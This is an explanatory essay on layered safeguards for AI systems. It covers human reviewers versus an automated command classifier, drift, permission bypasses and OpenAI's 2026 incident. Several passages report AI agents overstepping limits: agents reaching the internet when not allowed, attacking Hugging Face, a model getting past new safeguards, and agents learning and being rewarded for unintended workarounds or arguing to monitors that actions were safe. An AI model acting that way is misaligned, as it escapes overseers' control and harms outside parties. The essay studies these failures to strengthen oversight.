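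Evidence from ordinary use also supports the experiment's finding, but it is weaker. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, so the two groups may also have been doing different kinds of work.

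### What a person adds to the classifier

The table also shows that the classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 commands (11.0%), and that the person missed 110 of those 116 (10.4% of all commands). Adding a person would therefore have caught about one in twenty of the commands the classifier missed.

If people and the classifier failed independently, people would have caught 13.6% of the commands the classifier missed, the same rate as for the other commands. That would be about 16 of the 116, for a joint miss rate of 9.5%, but they caught six. If every tester saw a different command, chance alone would produce a shortfall this large less than 1% of the time. Anthropic does not say how many different commands it used, and if there were only a few, the shortfall is weaker evidence against independence.

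The most likely explanation is that some cases are harder than others, as Eckhardt and Lee argued for software. A command that looks routine may get past both a classifier and a tired reviewer.

The disappointing result comes mostly from the reviewer's low detection rate, and only a little from these shared misses. Even with perfect independence, a reviewer who catches 13.6% of harmful commands would add little to a classifier that already catches 89%. The size of the improvement also depends on which one you start with, since adding the classifier to the reviewer cuts the misses from 910 to 110.

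Anthropic tested the two separately, not in sequence, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would work together. A person who knew that a classifier had already approved a command might check it less carefully than these testers did, but someone who received three prompts a day instead of 60 might check each one properly.

### Trust in automation

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer instead of using one's own judgement. When the reviewer at the invented company opens the chemistry change, the screen shows a green tick from the automated check. The tick is usually right, so relying on it is sensible for ordinary changes. But a harmful change reaches the reviewer only if the automated check missed it, so every harmful change the reviewer sees has a green tick.

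A good automated check also makes the reviewer's targets rarer. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 changes are harmful and the check stops 90 of them. The reviewer then has to find the 10 harmful changes left among almost 100,000. If rare targets are as hard to find in text as in pictures, the reviewer would miss a larger share of the remaining harmful changes as the check improves. One layer would then weaken another even though they share no fault. People may also make less effort when they know somebody else is checking.

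*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company that moved much of its reviewing from people to software. The share of code changes that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The paper cites a warning from older research that people come to rely too much on automation when they can't keep up with what they supervise. Its data can't separate the effect of trust from that of overload, because the company's reviewers also had far more work to do.

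### Overload

The extra work came after the company's chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year. He would measure output by the number of merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that the company accepts into its software. He and colleagues analysed the records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

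| | Change from early 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer | 2.09 times as many |
| Pull requests in the whole company | 3.1 times as many |
| Developers who reviewed | 1.5 times as many |
| Pull requests per reviewer | 2.0 times as many |

Human reviewers kept up mainly by writing comments on a smaller share of pull requests, down from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. The total number of pull requests tripled while the share that a person reviewed fell, so the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

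Software quality did not obviously suffer. Engineers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. People still scrutinized AI-written changes, which drew about 9% more human comments than similar changes by the same author in the same month and took about 20% longer to get from first review to acceptance. A company could reasonably conclude that much of the old reviewing had been unnecessary.

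But that conclusion doesn't extend to deliberate harm. Engineers reverse a change when they notice that something has broken, and a well-made harmful change doesn't break anything its author's colleagues use. He and colleagues also acknowledge that their measures miss security incidents and gradual damage. They studied one company, which was unusually keen on AI and didn't limit spending on the tools, so other companies may see smaller changes.

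*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the open-source projects of 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-written ones was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared after adjusting for who had contributed them. The differences between contributors were larger. Among those labelled "fleet operators", apparently people who run many AI agents, the rate fell below 30%. It had been only about 50% in early 2024, before the agents were in use, so this group already worked with less review than others.

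*On Autopilot?* (2026) found less reviewing in a different sample, where most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without explicit review. Pull requests from contributors with little responsibility for the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. Ideally, newcomers would get more scrutiny, since they are the least familiar with the code and the least known to their colleagues.

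### The author's explanation

Reviewers usually see a change together with its author's explanation. In a note attached to the chemistry change, the author writes that it will make the assistant more useful to teachers. The reviewer reads the note first and then confirms that the change does this, but never asks what else it would do. Psychologists call this anchoring, where a first piece of information pulls later judgements towards it.

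The most direct evidence comes from software. Anthropic's engineers removed the agent's own messages from what the auto mode classifier sees, because an agent could otherwise argue that an action was safe or that the user had already agreed to it. When they tried including those messages and the output of the agent's tools, the classifier did worse on cases where agents had overstepped. They think this is partly because the agent's framing influenced the decision, although a longer record is also harder to read.

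They also tested the opposite extreme, a classifier that saw only the agent's actions. It missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things the user had plainly requested. The final version sees what the user asked for and what the agent did, without the agent's reasons. Although a human reviewer can question an author in ways the classifier can't, the distinction between a request and a justification is still useful. A reviewer needs to know what the company wanted from a change, but can form a view of its text before reading why the author thinks it is safe.

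The classifier's mistakes also resemble one that a person could easily make. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but accepted weak evidence that the user had agreed to it. For instance, it mistook a user's request to "clean up" some work for permission for the agent to overwrite the work's history. A reviewer at the invented company might likewise see that the weapons instruction has changed and assume that the safety team approved it.

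### Planting test cases

Rare targets are hard to find, so a company can plant some to make them less rare. In many countries, airport X-ray machines occasionally add a picture of a gun or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, then display a message that it was a test. Authorities use these pictures mainly to train staff and check their performance.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. Students searched for a T among Ls, and 10% of the real displays contained one. In some sessions, the researchers added 50 displays with a planted T and afterwards showed students where it was. The students then found more of the real targets, and false alarms stayed very low.

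The benefit was narrow. In another experiment, students looked for either a T or an O, but all the planted targets were the same letter. They became better at finding that letter but no better at finding the other. In a third experiment, one letter made up 80% of the planted targets. Eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling that letter and did not search more of the display, which may explain the narrow benefit. Overall, they found 75.6% of the real targets, compared with 68.0% without planted ones.

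This means that if the invented company writes its planted changes from its own guide, reviewers will get better at spotting what the guide describes but will still miss what it leaves out. The company should ask outsiders, such as the chemist, to write some of the changes. The planted changes must also look real. CREST's *What Improves People's Ability to Detect Rare Targets*, a guide for security staff, cautions that artificial threat images may not yet be realistic enough to make people feel that threats are more common.

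Other studies are less encouraging about planting cases. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more rare targets. Those bursts also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection over having two people read each image. This is a demanding comparison because a second reader may also improve detection, although Becker and colleagues describe the evidence for that as inconsistent.

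Several more obvious ideas have failed. Using an eye tracker to show people which parts of the display they had not looked at did not help them find rare targets. When people had to wait before answering, they still missed rare targets more often than common ones. Video recording improved detection overall but did not narrow this gap. The company should therefore not expect much from a rule that reviewers must keep a change open for five minutes.

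Planting harmful changes as tests also has drawbacks. If a reviewer reads 40 real changes a day, the company would have to add four or five harmful ones to bring their share up to 10%. It would also have to ensure that an approved test could never go live. Anthropic did this in its experiment by altering only the text that testers saw.

### Fewer and weightier decisions

Anthropic found that Claude Code users reject 3% of requests to run a single command but 39% of the plans that the agent presents before it starts work. Plans appear less often, cover more and are easier to relate to what the user wants, but the higher rejection rate doesn't by itself show that people review them better.

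The two rates don't establish this. Users may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, such as it being slow, ugly or based on a misunderstanding. Bad plans may also be much more common than bad commands. If 39 plans in 100 are unsuitable for ordinary reasons and one more contains something dangerous, a user could reject the 39 and approve the dangerous one. To find out how many dangerous plans users catch, Anthropic would have to plant some, as it did with dangerous commands. The high rejection rate does show that users are willing to reject plans, which is necessary but not sufficient for good review.

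Automated filtering can also reduce the number of decisions reviewers have to make. Suppose the company used a classifier that caught 89% of harmful changes and wrongly flagged 0.4% of safe ones. (These are Anthropic's figures for commands, from two different tests.) If 100 out of 100,000 changes were harmful, it would flag 89 of those and about 400 safe ones. A reviewer would then read about 490 changes instead of 100,000, and almost one in five would be harmful, which would make it much easier to pay attention.

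Eleven harmful changes would go live without a human review. A person reading all the other changes would on average have stopped fewer than one of the eleven if they caught only 5% of what the classifier missed, as in the experiment.

The larger danger comes from the reviewer's power to release flagged changes. Wolfe and colleagues measured a 16% miss rate when one picture in ten had a target. If the reviewer wrongly cleared harmful flagged changes at that rate, 14 would go live, more than the classifier let through. The company could require two approvals to release a flagged change, which would be practical because there would be few of them. Careful human review is still worthwhile for rare decisions with severe consequences, and Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

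He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes skip human review and to keep track of the code that people no longer read. Otherwise reviewers will make that choice themselves, change by change, whenever they are busy.

### Judging before reading the explanation

The company could hide the author's note until the reviewer has read the new instructions and written a sentence on what they would do. The reviewer would then compare that sentence with the note. If the reviewer wrote "loosens the rule on weapons" and the note mentions only teachers, the reviewer has a reason to ask questions. This adds a few minutes per change, so it suits a company that has already reduced the number of decisions. The evidence from Anthropic's classifier makes the idea plausible, but only a trial with human reviewers could show how much it helps.

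The wording of the question may also matter. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment by Taylor and colleagues in which people picked the item that looked *most like* the target instead of saying whether a target was present. The disadvantage of rare targets disappeared, but it came back in a later study when people also had to decide whether the item they had picked was a real target.

Similarly, reviewers could be required to name the line in each change that could do the most harm. Asking them for a yes-or-no decision as well would bring the difficulty back, so somebody else could make that decision, or the automated check could run extra tests on the named line. Having to answer a question about a change's contents makes it harder to approve the change without reading it, though a bored reviewer might always pick the first line.

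### Measuring what reviewers catch

Planted changes also let the company estimate its reviewers' detection rate, which may be more valuable than the improvement in attention. One planted change a week gives about 50 a year. If a reviewer catches seven of the 50, the true rate is probably between 7% and 26%. That range is wide, but it rules out the 90% that the earlier arithmetic assumed for every layer.

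Three independent checks, one of them a human reviewer, would let one in 1,000 harmful changes through if the reviewer missed 10% of them, but almost nine in 1,000 if the reviewer missed 86%, as Anthropic's testers did.

The company can run its automated check on the same planted changes and record what share of the check's misses the reviewers catch. In Anthropic's experiment, that share was only 5%. The company should also count the safe changes that reviewers reject, because anyone can reach a perfect detection rate by rejecting every change. If the company uses the results to punish reviewers, they will have a reason to warn each other when they recognise a test.

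## What happens when safeguards get in the way of useful work?

Reviewers can catch a harmful change only if somebody sends it to them. At the invented company, every layer also slows down people who are doing nothing wrong, and they have good reasons to ask to bypass it. Over time, the company can lose a layer without anyone deciding to remove it.

Suppose the automated check takes two hours and wrongly blocks one safe change in ten. One Friday evening, the assistant is giving out the wrong number for a poison helpline, and the platform administrator sensibly lets the product team skip the check to correct it. The next week, another team asks to skip the check for a spelling correction because skipping it had gone well the week before. The requests keep coming, so the administrator adds a "skip" button. A year later, staff press it for a third of all changes and new employees think this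 is the normal procedure, but the company's safety document still counts the check as one of five layers.

Safety researchers call this drift, the gradual loosening of safeguards through small changes that each seem reasonable. It is hard to notice because skipping a check usually has no bad result. If one change in 1,000 is harmful and the check would catch 90% of those, there is an 84% chance that it would have caught nothing in 200 skipped changes. If the other layers independently stop 90% of the harmful changes that the check would have caught, the chance that 200 skips do no extra harm rises to 98%. Staff will almost certainly see no harm from skipping the check, and they may reasonably conclude that it was a waste of time.

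### Rasmussen's three boundaries

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, described the general problem in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured everyday work as movement inside a space bounded by bankruptcy, a workload staff can't cope with, and accidents. Managers look for cheaper ways to work, which moves the organisation away from bankruptcy, and staff look for easier ways, which moves it away from overload. Both movements tend to bring it closer to accidents. People feel costs and workload every day, but they often discover where the safety boundary was only after crossing it.

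Rasmussen thought defence in depth was especially prone to this because, when several defences protect against the same accident, breaking one has no visible effect to warn people. Whether one person's shortcut is safe also depends on the shortcuts other people are taking. The invented company's reviewer might skim changes, assuming the automated check will catch anything serious, while the administrator lets people skip the check, assuming a reviewer reads every change. Either shortcut would be defensible if the other person were following the written design.

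He recommended making the boundary visible to the people near it, because campaigns against individual shortcuts do not remove the pressure that causes them. The invented company could do this by planting test changes, which reveal a weakened layer before a real harmful change does.

### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Each joint had two rubber seals, called O-rings, so that the second could back up the first, but cold weather stiffened both.

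In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the years before the accident. The joint's design did not allow for any damage to the seals, but engineers found some after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They analysed it, concluded that the joint had held with a margin to spare, and accepted the damage as a tolerable risk. This gave them a precedent when it happened again, and as later flights brought worse damage, they widened the range they considered normal. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which a group comes to accept as normal something its own standards once ruled out.

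Vaughan argued that engineers and managers had mostly followed the rules and had formally reviewed each decision to accept the damage, although many people had blamed managers for knowingly breaking safety rules to keep to a schedule. After a seal burned through in 1985, NASA placed a constraint on further launches, and the manager of the booster project formally waived it before each later flight, including the last.

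Drift is easier to recognise after an accident than before one, because organisations accept thousands of small anomalies, most of them harmless, and investigators already know which one mattered. Neither Rasmussen nor Vaughan provides a formula for deciding which exception to refuse. Their work does give the invented company a reason to count its exceptions and to set a number at which it must reconsider the rule, before that number seems normal.

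### The compliance budget

Adam Beautement, Angela Sasse and Mike Wonham studied drift from the individual employee's point of view. For *The Compliance Budget* (2008), they interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not follow security rules. The employees weighed the burden of following a rule against its benefits to themselves and their employer. The researchers concluded that people will put up with only so much effort for their employer's benefit, and called this limit the compliance budget. Every rule uses some of the budget, and once it runs out, people are much less likely to follow any rule that takes further effort.

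The effect of a safeguard therefore depends on what else the company asks of the same people. Suppose an engineer at the invented company will spend at most 30 minutes a day on safety procedures. Security logins take five minutes and chasing reviewers takes 20, so a new form that takes 15 minutes would bring the total to 40. The engineer will probably drop whichever step is easiest to skip, which may be one of the most useful.

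The budget can change. Staff may put more effort into a check if a manager explains what it has caught, and a faster check uses less of their patience. Seventeen interviews can show how some employees reason, but not how common that reasoning is. The word "budget" also suggests a quantity that could be measured in minutes, but the interviewers did not try to measure it.

### How many people switch off permission prompts?

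Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can avoid permission prompts in two main ways. They can write a rule that allows certain commands to run without a prompt, or start a session in a mode that bypasses permission checks. In its August 2026 post, Anthropic published figures on both for shell commands, which are typed instructions that let a program do almost anything on a computer.

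| What users did | How common it was |
|---|---|
| Wrote a rule allowing shell commands without a prompt | 49.5% of active command-line users in June 2026 |
| Allowed every shell command | 5% |
| Allowed a general-purpose tool such as Python, which is almost as broad in practice | A further 43% |
| Had used the bypass mode or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% of users |
| Began with permission checks bypassed | 25% of interactive sessions |

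The 5% and 43% appear to be shares of all active command-line users. If so, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that lets almost anything through. Some may not have realised this. A Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger, even though allowing Python sounds like permission to use just one tool.

The figures don't measure harm or show that these users were reckless. Someone who bypasses the checks may be running the agent on a disposable machine that holds nothing valuable, where prompts would only waste time. A few heavy users could account for many of the 25% of sessions, and the 62% includes people who chose "don't ask again" once. Skipping the prompts also removes less protection than it appears to, since most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved the dangerous command when they saw a prompt.

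Anthropic was arguing for a change to its own product, so it had little reason to look for good explanations of these settings. Whatever the explanation, a quarter of interactive sessions lack a layer that the design seems to include. An organisation that counts permission prompts as protection in every session is overestimating its safety. It would not find any rule-breaking, because the settings are a normal part of the product.

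The share of users with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. We should expect some growth when exceptions are permanent. Suppose that each week, 1% of the users who have no exception create one. If they never delete it, 41% of users will have one after a year, but if each exception expires after four weeks, the share settles at about 4%.

Anthropic's auto mode, which replaces the prompts with a classifier, is partly an attempt to make safety less of a burden for the user. While it is on, it ignores the broadest rules but keeps the narrower ones. Anthropic reports that the payroll company Gusto adopted it because prompt fatigue was pushing engineers towards bypassing checks altogether, and that the classifier has since blocked something in about 10% of Gusto's sessions. Business customers who use auto mode also complete about 25% more code changes. This is a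 loose estimate of how much the prompts slow people down, since enthusiastic users may both adopt new features and write more code, but it is large enough to explain why people avoid the prompts.

### Three ways to look for drift in a company

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) modelled a whole company instead of one safeguard. The company was a generic AI developer whose engineers use an AI agent to write code. The researchers asked how it could lose the ability to check, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They chose three methods from systems safety, a branch of engineering that studies how accidents arise from interactions between parts that may each be working properly.

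| Method | What the analyst looks for | An example of what Carlucci and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) | Responsibilities missing from an organisation's plans | Published safety frameworks describe controls without naming who writes the policies behind them |
| Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) | Orders that someone could give wrongly, too late or not at all | Staff could stop a misbehaving agent only after it had done the damage |
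| Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) | Ordinary variations in work that could add up to a failure | Safeguards that work as designed could all weaken together |

STECA also showed that, in the published material, somebody has authority to widen the use of a model temporarily before an audit, but nobody has matching authority to narrow it. A company might have such a person and not mention it. If it has no such person, any drift will be toward wider use.

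The STPA example concerns delay. The developers' public accounts describe monitoring that checks an agent's work after a session has finished, so a warning could arrive after a reviewer has accepted the code. A slow decision procedure would add to the delay.

### Four patterns of decay

Carlucci and colleagues used FRAM to identify four ways in which a well-designed system could decay through normal use.

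The first is correlated drift. In their model, one policy function, run by the safety team, company leaders and security staff, sets the coding standards that engineers follow, the limits on the agent, the review requirements and the thresholds for monitoring alerts. If its policies loosen, all four loosen at once. Exceptions accumulate, staff remove alerts that have never caught a real problem, and review rules stay the same while the number of changes grows. Each adjustment makes sense, but they all respond to the same pressures and all reduce safety.

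Drift of this kind can undo most of the benefit of layering, even if the layers share no blind spot. Take five independent layers that each miss 10% of harmful changes, and suppose again that each could stop a change by itself. One harmful change in 100,000 gets through. If a deadline raises every layer's miss rate to 30%, 243 in 100,000 get through. If this happens one week in ten, each layer's average miss rate is only 12%, and multiplying the averages gives 2.5 in 100,000. The true figure is about 25, because the miss rates all rise in the same weeks.

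The second pattern begins when the company replaces the model. The new model may be able to do things the old one could not, but staff designed the monitoring around the old model's habits. Unlike drift, this gap appears all at once. The invented company's automated check would have the same weakness if its test requests were the ones the previous model used to fail on.

In the third pattern, the agent's errors become part of the company's code. The agent writes code, tests and documentation, then uses them as a guide in later work. Engineers and automated tools also use them to judge what is normal. Suppose the agent regularly forgets to check whether a user is allowed to see a file. If the tests it writes also leave this out, the faulty code will pass, and every new piece of code built on it will make the mistake look more like standard practice.

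The last pattern is anchored review, in which the agent's explanation steers the reviewer, as the author's note did with the chemistry change. Carlucci and colleagues stress that this would affect even a careful reviewer with plenty of time.

FRAM is meant for studying what people really do, but Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents, which describe how companies intend to work. They therefore present the patterns as possibilities, without claiming that any company shows them. They also used a language model to suggest candidate patterns, then discarded two, one because it was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed. Other analysts could have drawn up a different list. FRAM also assumes that everyone is trying to do the job properly, so it is poorly suited to studying an employee or an agent who wants to evade the safeguards.

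Measurements from other settings support two components of correlated drift, in which safety layers loosen together. Anthropic's figures show permission exceptions accumulating among its customers, rather than within the company. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, code changes grew much faster than the number of people reviewing them. Neither source shows all the layers at one AI developer loosening together, and only developers have the records that could show this.

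### OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and reporters have since described several earlier warnings. The best documented are in emails seen by the New York Times. In *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*, Frenkel, Volz and Freedman report that two employees told senior executives months before the attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no further security measures.

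Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises two later signs described in OpenAI's technical report. Around the end of May, an internal team noticed agents using the internet when they were not allowed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

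A third account concerns the isolated environments in which OpenAI tests its models. Three people familiar with the company's practices told Reuters that employees often altered these environments for their work and that nobody consistently tested the changes for security problems. According to the Reuters report, carried in NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, OpenAI also did not review the environments regularly. This account comes closest to drift as Rasmussen described it, because each change presumably helped somebody finish a task, and no one had the job of looking at the combined effect.

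OpenAI disputes the broader account. A spokesman told Frenkel and colleagues that the company takes security concerns seriously, has internal channels for raising them and acted immediately on flaws that outside researchers found. He also said the company needed to move faster on security. In his published reply, he neither confirmed nor denied the exchange about deadlines. Another spokesperson told Reuters that OpenAI invests heavily in security, and the company said it now reviews its internal tools regularly. NDTV reports that a senior executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work in August.

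The employees spoke to the New York Times anonymously, and people whose warnings came true may remember them as clearer than they were. But the reporters saw the messages themselves, so the evidence does not rest on memory alone. The decision on 27 June is harder to judge. The company was testing whether its models could hack, so staff expected suspicious activity. They may have come to regard such alerts as normal, as the engineers Vaughan studied did with damaged seals, or they may have misjudged this one case. To tell which, an investigator would need to know how many similar alerts they had already dismissed.

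The models also faced pressure to get round obstacles. Axios reports that in one training run, agents increasingly learned to look for unintended methods when their intended tools were missing or broken. OpenAI's training process sometimes rewarded them when those methods worked. An engineer praised for meeting a deadline by skipping a check learns a similar lesson.

### David Robinson's resignation

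Later in 2026, David Robinson resigned from OpenAI and published an essay in *The Atlantic* that called the company's culture broken. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, he had spent three and a half years there, helped draft its framework for dangerous capabilities and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. He objected most to "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems appear.

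Robinson compared this with nuclear power and aviation. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* quotes him as writing that AI companies work with "far less redundancy and rigor", even though an irreversible loss of control would do more harm than a meltdown. He wanted AI companies to draw on the safety expertise of other fields. He also wanted new science that could ensure models behave well when unobserved, and he wanted it before anyone builds much more capable models.

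OpenAI replied that it keeps its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* adds that OpenAI is working with more outside evaluators and improving its monitoring during training. OpenAI had paused training and shelved a model that autumn, which partly supports its reply, though it made these decisions after the incidents.

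The case for iterative deployment is also stronger than Robinson's criticism might suggest. Users find faults that no test anticipates, and aviation itself learned a great deal from crashes. The method works when each failure is small enough to recover from. Robinson objects that this will stop being true as models become more capable, and OpenAI can't answer him by pointing to past failures it repaired. He is well placed to judge the company's attitude to safety, but that judgement can't establish which layer was missing or broken in July.

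### Did the layers fail, or had nobody installed them?

An essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology argues that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, but OpenAI did not use them. Control methods are safeguards outside the model, as opposed to training the model to behave well. The essay also claims that existing standards for running an organisation would have prevented the incident. According to the essay, AI companies endorse defence in depth but have put most of their effort into training. If so, the attack reveals little about how well defence in depth works, because OpenAI had not really tried it.

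The employees' emails support this reading, since they describe a request for better monitoring that the company turned down. The alert of 27 June fits it less well, because the detection layer worked and the people who could have halted the test chose not to. More monitoring would not have helped if the staff had treated its alerts the same way. Frenkel and colleagues also report that in September OpenAI's latest model got past newly added safeguards and reached the internet.

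The essay describes the control of AI agents as an unsolved problem that will need more investment as agents become more capable. It also acknowledges that earlier work was too confident that companies would take basic precautions. Its disagreement with people who blame the layers is therefore mostly about what happened in July, and each side is partly right about different layers. OpenAI lacked some monitoring that its staff had asked for, and it did not act on a warning from the monitoring it had. Nobody can rerun July with the missing controls in place, so the claim that they "would have prevented" what happened is plausible, but the available evidence can't confirm it.

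These problems have different remedies. A company can install a missing layer if it is willing to spend the money and time. If a layer was in place but failed, buying another like it may not help, and the company has to find out why people ignored the alert. A layer that has become less effective over time is harder to identify because the company's records will still list it as installed. Knowing when it last stopped a planted test case would help identify it.

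### Is the strictest rule the safest?

Making every rule as strict as possible after an incident like this can let more harmful changes through, because staff avoid rules that hold up their work. Suppose the invented company introduces a full safety review that takes a week and catches 90% of the harmful changes submitted to it. Staff can't wait a week for routine work, so they label 40% of changes as emergencies to skip the review, which then stops only 54% of harmful changes. A one-hour review that catches only 70%, but that staff skip for just 5% of changes, stops 66.5%.

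This calculation assumes that harmful changes take the emergency route no more often than safe ones. A dishonest author will take it every time, whether 40% or 5% of colleagues do the same. So reducing exceptions protects the company mainly from mistakes, and it also has to put a check on the emergency route to protect itself from a dishonest insider.

Strict rules can also delay repairs. If every change to the assistant's instructions has to wait two weeks, a newly discovered gap in the rule on weapons stays open that long.

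The company has at least four ways to limit a risky action, and they suit different kinds of work.

| Method | Where it works best | What it costs honest staff | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the action | Actions that almost nobody legitimately needs | Nothing for most people, a lot for the few with a real need | People do the same thing with another tool |
| Delay it | Changes that are hard to reverse and not urgent | Waiting | A known fault stays in place, or staff call everything urgent |
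| Narrow the permission | Routine work with predictable needs | Effort to set up, but little afterwards | People widen the permission whenever it gets in the way |
| Allow an emergency exception | Rare and urgent needs | Writing a record and answering questions later | The exception becomes routine |

Blocking an action disrupts work least when people rarely have a legitimate need for it. Anthropic's classifier is designed never to approve sending a user's code or passwords to an outside destination. Someone who needs to do this has to deliberately bypass the block by leaving auto mode or running the command by hand.

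Claude Code handles ordinary blocks less strictly. If the classifier blocks an agent three times in a row, or 20 times in a session, the program goes back to asking the user to approve each action. This prevents a mistaken classifier from stopping work, but it also leaves a human to review a persistently misbehaving agent, and human review was the weaker check in Anthropic's experiment. A user who has just seen three refusals may be more alert than the testers were, but Anthropic has not published a test of this.

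A delay gives people time to notice a problem before it reaches the public. The invented company could make new instructions wait a day but let anyone on duty restore an earlier, approved version at once. It should be wary of a broader rule that lets every "safety improvement" skip the wait, because somebody would have to decide what counts as one, and whoever wrote the chemistry change could easily have described it that way.

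Narrower permissions use little of the compliance budget because they add no steps to normal work. The company could let the product team edit the assistant's tone and teaching advice but not the section on weapons. This would have stopped a direct edit to the weapons instruction, but someone could still add a line to the teaching section instructing the assistant to trust anyone who claims to be a chemistry teacher, so the company would still need a review.

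### Emergency exceptions that expire

Hospitals have long experience with emergency exceptions. Many electronic record systems let doctors open the file of a patient they are not treating if they give a reason. Staff call this "breaking the glass", after the cover on a fire alarm. The system logs each use so that someone can check it later. In a 2006 study, Lillian Røstad and Ole Edsberg examined the access logs of one hospital system and found that staff used these exceptions routinely. There were too many to check them all, so the log offered little protection against misuse.

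The invented company could reduce this risk with four conditions:

- The person who needs an exception can't grant it.
- Each exception covers one change, and never a person or a type of work.
- The permission to skip a layer ends automatically after a few hours.
- The record goes to someone outside the product team, who reads it the next working day and can reverse the change.

When an exception expires, the company should withdraw the permission but not automatically undo the change. Undoing it would bring back the wrong helpline number on Saturday morning. The correction can stay live while it goes through the check it skipped. The exception should also leave the other layers in place. A change that skips the automated check still needs a reviewer, and the monitoring lead could watch it more closely for the first day.

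Carlucci and colleagues suggest that auditors check how many exceptions a company has and how old they are. A jump from two a month to 20 is a sign that the normal route has become too slow or that people have stopped taking it seriously. If staff keep renewing the same exception, the company should either change the rule openly or refuse the next request.

NASA's experience shows that records and expiry dates are not enough. It recorded its waivers of the launch constraint and needed a new one before each flight, but the same manager could grant it every time. The invented company could make each renewal harder to get than the last. The head of operations might approve the first, while the third might need approval from someone with no stake in the launch date.

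A dishonest employee could still invent an emergency. If the employee who wrote the chemistry change reports that the assistant is refusing to tell schools how to handle a dangerous spill, a hurried manager may well grant an exception. Next-day review would limit the exposure to about a day, or a weekend if the request comes on a Friday, and the company would know who had asked for the exception. Even a day may be too long for changes to the weapons section, so the company could limit emergency changes there to restoring an earlier approved text or taking the assistant offline.

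## Can adding a layer make a system less safe?

After somebody misuses an emergency exception, the invented company may want to add another check. That check could make the system less safe if it weakens the other layers or does harm itself, and the earlier arithmetic didn't account for either possibility.

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) questioned both assumptions in response to calls for more guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He warned that extra guards could make a site less secure because one of them might be working for the attackers, each guard might rely on the others, and managers who feel safer might take more risks.

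### The engine that destroys the others

Sagan explains the first danger with the example of a spare aircraft engine. It keeps the plane in the air if the others stop, but it can also explode or catch fire and bring the plane down. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints a passage in which he assumes that 40% of engine failures destroy all the other engines.

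Suppose each engine fails on a small fraction p of flights, and the plane can land with any one engine working. With one engine, the plane crashes on a fraction p of its flights. With two, it crashes on about 0.8p, because either engine can fail destructively. With three, it crashes on about 1.2p, so it is more dangerous than with one. The shared part of the risk grows with each engine added, whereas in the beta-factor model it stays the same however many copies there are.

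Forty per cent is far too high for a real jet engine, but a much smaller share can have the same effect. A third engine helps only when the other two fail by coincidence, which is extremely rare if engines are reliable. If p is one in 100,000, the third engine does more harm than good when more than about one in 100,000 failures is destructive. According to Sagan, Boeing used this kind of analysis when it decided to give its 777 two engines.

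Like an extra engine, an extra guard can make a system less safe if the guard might join the attackers. In their guide to insider threats, Bunn and Sagan describe the murder of the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi in 1984. Officials had posted more guards at her home after death threats, and she was shot by two of her guards, one who had protected her for years and one who was newly added. CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017), a recorded discussion at Stanford, adds that the two had conspired to be on duty together. The case only partly supports Sagan's argument, since the long-serving guard might have killed her alone. The guide also cites a database in which guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry. This makes guards a serious risk, but it doesn't show that sites with more guards suffer more thefts.

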